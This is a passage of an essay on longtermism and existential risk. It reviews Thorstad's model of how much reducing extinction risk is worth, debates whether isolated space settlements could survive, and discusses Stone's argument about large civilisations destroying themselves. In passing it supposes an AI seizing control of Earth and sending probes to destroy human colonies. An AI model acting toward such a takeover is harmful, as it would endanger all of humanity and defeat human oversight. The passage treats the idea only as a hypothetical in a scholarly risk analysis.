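The choice between speed and caution and the importance of preventing extinction now both depend on how much value lies ahead. Thorstad examines this in *High risk, low reward*, a paper that Rendall's essay discusses. He begins with a model by Ord in which every century has the same value and the same risk. In this model, reducing this century's risk by a tenth gains only a tenth of a century's value, whether that risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. When the risk is higher, the reduction saves more lives now, but the survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out.

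Preventing extinction is worth much more if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is r per century for P dangerous centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. Let v be the value of one century, and V the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × (1 − (1 − r)^P) + f × r × (1 − r)^(P − 1) × V.

The first part is never worth more than a fraction f of one century. In the second, f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(P − 1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. The table gives Thorstad's results, measured in centuries like the present one, for a one-tenth reduction in this century's risk when r is 20 per cent.

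| Risk per century after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk during a dangerous period is very valuable only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. The person who faces this risk for only a weekend should do almost anything to survive it. Someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

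Thorstad doubts that settling space could reduce risk that much. It would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates that natural dangers make up less than a thousandth of this century's risk. He attributes most of the rest to engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine could take control of Earth and then fail to defeat a few colonists on Mars. The distance between stars could give people years to prepare, but they would get that protection only after many millennia, and the dangerous period would already have been long by then.

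Rendall answers that not every settlement has to survive. Some groups would leave the Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and deliberately cut off contact. A hostile program or a dangerous ideology needs somebody to receive it, so a few of these isolated settlements might last even if all the others fell. Commenters on Rendall's essay doubted this. Titotal argued that an intelligence able to kill everyone on Earth could send probes to destroy much weaker colonies, since a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in ten years. Kai Williams noted that any colony off the Earth would need advanced technology just to stay alive.

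Hermits could make a large difference if the main threats spread by communication and some colonies became self-sufficient soon. They would be no safer than anyone else from vacuum decay. A galaxy full of hermits would also be harder to supervise, since any of them could start a catastrophe without warning the others.

A risk that grows with the number of settlements makes Thorstad's second condition much harder to meet. He considers a case in which the value of successive centuries grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread in every direction. If the risk stays at 0.2 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 75 million times as much as the present century. But if each new settlement adds its own risk, g, per century, the total risk rises as settlements multiply. The expected total then can't exceed about 1/g settlement-centuries, however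 fast the civilisation grows.

That limit can still be very large. If this century and the next each carry a 20 per cent risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of reaching safety by 1.6 percentage points. If g were one in ten trillion, the gain would be up to 160 billion settlement-centuries. If a full galaxy instead lasted a billion years without a catastrophe, the gain would be 100,000 times larger. One reader of Stone's essay, David Mathers, called the argument very bad news for longtermism, the view that today's most important choices are those that affect the distant future. On these figures, the argument removes nearly all of the value longtermists might hope for, but leaves far more than the present century contains.

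How much the danger matters depends on which version of Stone's claim is true. Keys accepted that more than half of very large civilisations might destroy themselves. If 60 per cent did, and the failures were worth nothing, the expected value of becoming one would fall by 60 per cent. This hardly matters when estimates of the future's value differ by many powers of ten. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) discusses a future of 10^52 people, and 40 per cent of that is still 4 × 10^51.

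If only one in a million large civilisations survived, the expected value of the future would fall a millionfold, and preventing extinction today would lose most of its special importance. In 2024, Stone wrote that longtermists should then either turn to problems such as factory farming or find a way for a galaxy-wide civilisation to survive. Even a partial solution that raised the survival rate from one in a million to one in 1,000 would make the future 1,000 times as valuable in expectation.

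Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that physics dooms nearly every large civilisation and a 40 per cent chance that it dooms none. The expected value is again about 40 per cent of the original, nearly all of it from the possibility that growth is safe. But in this case research could show which possibility is true before anybody leaves, which it couldn't do if each civilisation's fate were a matter of separate luck. A pause is therefore worth more when the danger depends on a fact that all settlements share.
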